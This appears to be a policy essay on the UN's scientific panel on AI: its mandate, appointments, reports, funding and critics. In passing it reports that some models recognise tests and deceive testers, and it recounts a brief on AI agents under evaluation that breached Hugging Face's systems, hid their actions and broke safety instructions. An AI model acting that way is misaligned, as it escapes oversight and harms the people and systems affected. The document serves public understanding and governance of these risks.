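Most countries had no adviser on Bengio's report. Meanwhile, an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres had spent nearly a year studying the gaps in international discussions of AI. It concluded that these discussions needed a common factual basis (Minkara, 2026) and recommended a scientific panel open to the whole world. Governments agreed to the idea in September 2024, and on 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the panel's terms without a vote.

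The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, contains these main rules:

- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years.
- Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
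- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.
- The panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. It may inform policy but not prescribe it.
- It may not deal with military uses of AI.

The last rule probably made agreement possible, but it excludes a major subject. A similar rule would have barred the atomic energy consultants of 1946 from discussing atomic weapons.

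The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had insisted on a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that Guterres hoped the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing".

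The United States objected partly to regulatory powers that the panel does not have. But scientific findings can create pressure for rules, as critics of the science court pointed out, and the United States had more to lose from such pressure than any other country. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote.

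### A report in six weeks

The members first met in March and had to prepare something for a UN meeting in early July. They came from 37 countries and included computer scientists, physicians, economists, a philosopher and a journalist. The journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, became co-chair with Bengio.

The co-chairs described the panel's work to the Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members divided themselves into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and could read each other's drafts and attend each other's meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, at least one volunteer from each group joined an editorial team that met weekly. Ressa told the delegates that putting 40 brilliant people together did not make agreement easy, but "makes disagreement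 more precise." The panel wrote the text in about a month and a half, using figures up to May.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. It warned above all that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be very hard for AI, the top score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel also noted that such scores can mislead because a model may have memorised published answers, some models can tell when they are being tested, and some have deceived their testers.

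The members gave as much attention to who controls the technology. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Most countries therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, much as developing countries in the 1970s depended on imported machines.

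Benefits also varied with local conditions. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and this prevented many cases of blindness because clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified. The effect on jobs differed between countries too. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

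Governments were to discuss the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that resolution 79/325 also created. The resolution gives the Dialogue no power to make rules. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary, and the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting are to look for "common understandings" that governments might later build on.

This division of labour was deliberate. At the launch on 1 July, reporters repeatedly asked Bengio and Ressa what governments should do. One asked why they had not proposed an international body to test models before release, since the American government had just lifted an 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. He said that when truth mixes with people's preferences, "the truth gets distorted", and cited the arguments over the IPCC's summaries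 (transcript from the United Nations). Guterres, who had no such restriction, had opened the event by telling governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

Arthur Kantrowitz made the same distinction for his science court, and the panel has found it just as hard to maintain. For example, its members wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI work in more languages, which is a recommendation, though one that few governments would object to.

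### The September brief

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders were gathering in New York, the panel published an "advance unedited version" of its first thematic brief. The brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents, especially more capable ones. Bengio said three conditions that researchers had long warned about had now come together outside a laboratory: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The members thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Their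 deeper worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat uncertainty about it as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. They reviewed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and having independent experts examine them, but warned that these practices may not be enough for agents that can understand safeguards and plan around them.

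The brief shows that an international panel can respond to an event within months. The US Office of Technology Assessment usually needed far longer for a full study, and the IPCC needs years. But the UN panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, which could make them easier to attack, like the US office's quick paper on missile defence. Less scrutiny is reasonable for a brief on one incident, as long as the members return to the subject in the annual report and correct any mistakes.

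### When evidence comes too late

Bengio's first full report called the central difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The UN panel uses the same term and adds that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. The dilemma resembles David Collingridge's dilemma of control, but AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did. Leaded petrol took more than a decade to win most of the American market, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

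Some evidence is late because research takes time. Bengio told reporters that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years. The panel cites an estimate that the best systems can complete certain software tasks of a length that doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for two years, the systems on sale when a study appeared could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as the studied systems could. Even the panel's annual report would fall behind, because the tasks would become three to eight times as long in 12 months. A finding that AI has had little effect on employment may therefore be correct about the past but a poor guide to the next year.

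Companies hold other evidence, such as how people use their models and the results of their own tests, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to share. In a third group of cases, nobody has the evidence, either because a model behaved well only when it recognised a test or because the feared event has never happened.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, most of them at American universities, proposed a way to reduce the problem in the journal *Science* in July 2025. Governments usually treat evidence as something that they receive from scientists before making policy. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should also produce evidence. They wanted governments to:

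- encourage companies to test models before release, with help from outsiders who disclose who paid them and how much access they had
- require large developers to publish more about their safety practices
- monitor harm after release, with clear rules on who must report what
- protect researchers from lawsuits and bans when they probe a model in good faith, as American law already does in cybersecurity

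These measures would mainly reveal evidence that companies hold or gather evidence that nobody has collected. They cost much less than a ban, and a government would not regret them if AI proved fairly safe. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended defences that a government can justify without settling how dangerous AI is, because they are useful with or without AI. Examples include making software more secure and checking who buys the materials for a biological weapon.

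The proposal helps less in the remaining cases. More testing helps little if models can recognise tests, and a reporting system would record a catastrophe too late to prevent it. Research can also become an excuse for delay, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge it did with tobacco, or come under the manufacturers' control, as it did with leaded petrol. A government that orders more research should therefore decide beforehand who will do the research and what result would lead the government to act.

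Bengio's 2025 report described two arrangements of this kind. A company or government can commit itself to a particular safeguard if a test shows a particular danger, or a government can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The second puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Cambridge review board did with recombinant DNA. Some companies have already acted without proof of harm. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. But, as the UN panel points out, the companies set the thresholds for such safeguards themselves, and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

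### Who chose the experts, and who pays?

The appointment of the members has drawn criticism from opposite sides. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Oweke argues that governments ignore a panel that takes no account of their circumstances and distrust one that they can steer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, which would have let governments object in public without changing the scientists' words.

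Others think the members are already too close to governments. Ukraine abstained from the vote because of Russia's nominee, who the Ukrainian delegate said had links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that member states appoint the panel and that its reports follow a political calendar, and asked whether governments could filter its findings. The panel has a good answer to this last question, since its members had full discretion over the July report and it stated in September that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

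Independence from industry is harder to show. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Such people know things about AI that few academics do, and the United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. But resolution 79/325 does not require the panel to publish its members' declarations, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the July report. The report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not state how much each gave or on what conditions. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended the panel, so this criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

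On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, and the brief published four days earlier was critical of OpenAI. Still, readers cannot judge the ties without seeing the declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database, and the panel could do the same without waiting for governments to agree.

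### Agreement and overlap

A group that compromises drops its most reassuring claims along with its most alarming ones. Ressa was therefore not quite right to call the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" on the grounds that 40 people could agree only on well-supported claims. Under the panel's disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings all 40 accept. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but Tucker and colleagues complained that it had smoothed disagreement over. Six weeks was very little time to do better, but the 2027 report could adopt the IPCC's terms for uncertainty and its annex for unresolved disputes.

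The panel also covers much of the same ground as the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio helps to lead both.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Who chooses the experts? | A bureau that governments elect | The chair's team; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
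| What can governments do to the text? | Comment on drafts and approve the summary | Comment through their advisers | Nothing before publication |
| How often? | Every six or seven years | Every year, with updates | Every year, with briefs |

There are reasons to keep both the UN panel and Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel considers development, culture and human rights more fully, and represents countries that had no part in the Bletchley summit. The International AI Safety Report is more specialised and has had more time for review. But the UN panel cites that report as evidence, including for its statement that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, so a minister should not count them as two independent opinions when they agree.

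### A definition without people

A definition can also influence an assessment. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from "experience represented by data". *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act restored "designed to operate", but the panel's definition contains neither phrase. Salvaggio argues that the change makes AI look like something that acts by itself, and that policies based on the definition will overlook the people who build AI.

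The panel's defenders can reply that a definition of a car need not mention its manufacturer. Elsewhere in the report, the members say that private firms decide what data to use, which safeguards to add and when to release a model. They also name design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm to human rights and democracy, in a passage that Salvaggio praises. His criticism therefore applies more to the definition than to the report as a whole, but legislators often copy definitions and rarely the chapters that follow. Adding a few words about the people who design and train these systems would fix the definition without making it less accurate.

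### Depending on the companies' own data

Tucker and colleagues noticed that the panel warns against relying on developers to assess themselves, yet takes much of its evidence on capabilities from developers and organisations close to them. The panel's members have little choice, because their mandate under resolution 79/325 is to review existing research, and they have no right to demand data or test a model. They could still say which findings come from a company and how far outsiders have confirmed them.

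The comparison with the IPCC is least helpful on access to data. Climate scientists also assess other people's research, but much of their data comes from public satellites, weather stations and universities, so oil companies cannot withhold the temperature record. The UN panel also lacks its own laboratories, which the planners of the Atomic Development Authority had considered essential. Ressa told reporters that one remedy would be to give independent evaluators access to data on how AI systems behave in use, while protecting users' privacy. Governments would have to require this, and the laws of the United States and China matter most. The United States voted against the panel, while China voted for it and asked it to concentrate on helping poorer countries build capacity.

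The panel also has to find money. The resolution provides for a secretariat "within existing resources" and leaves other costs to voluntary contributions. In his June briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will be ready in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In the session that opens that September, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel, which by then will have published one full report.
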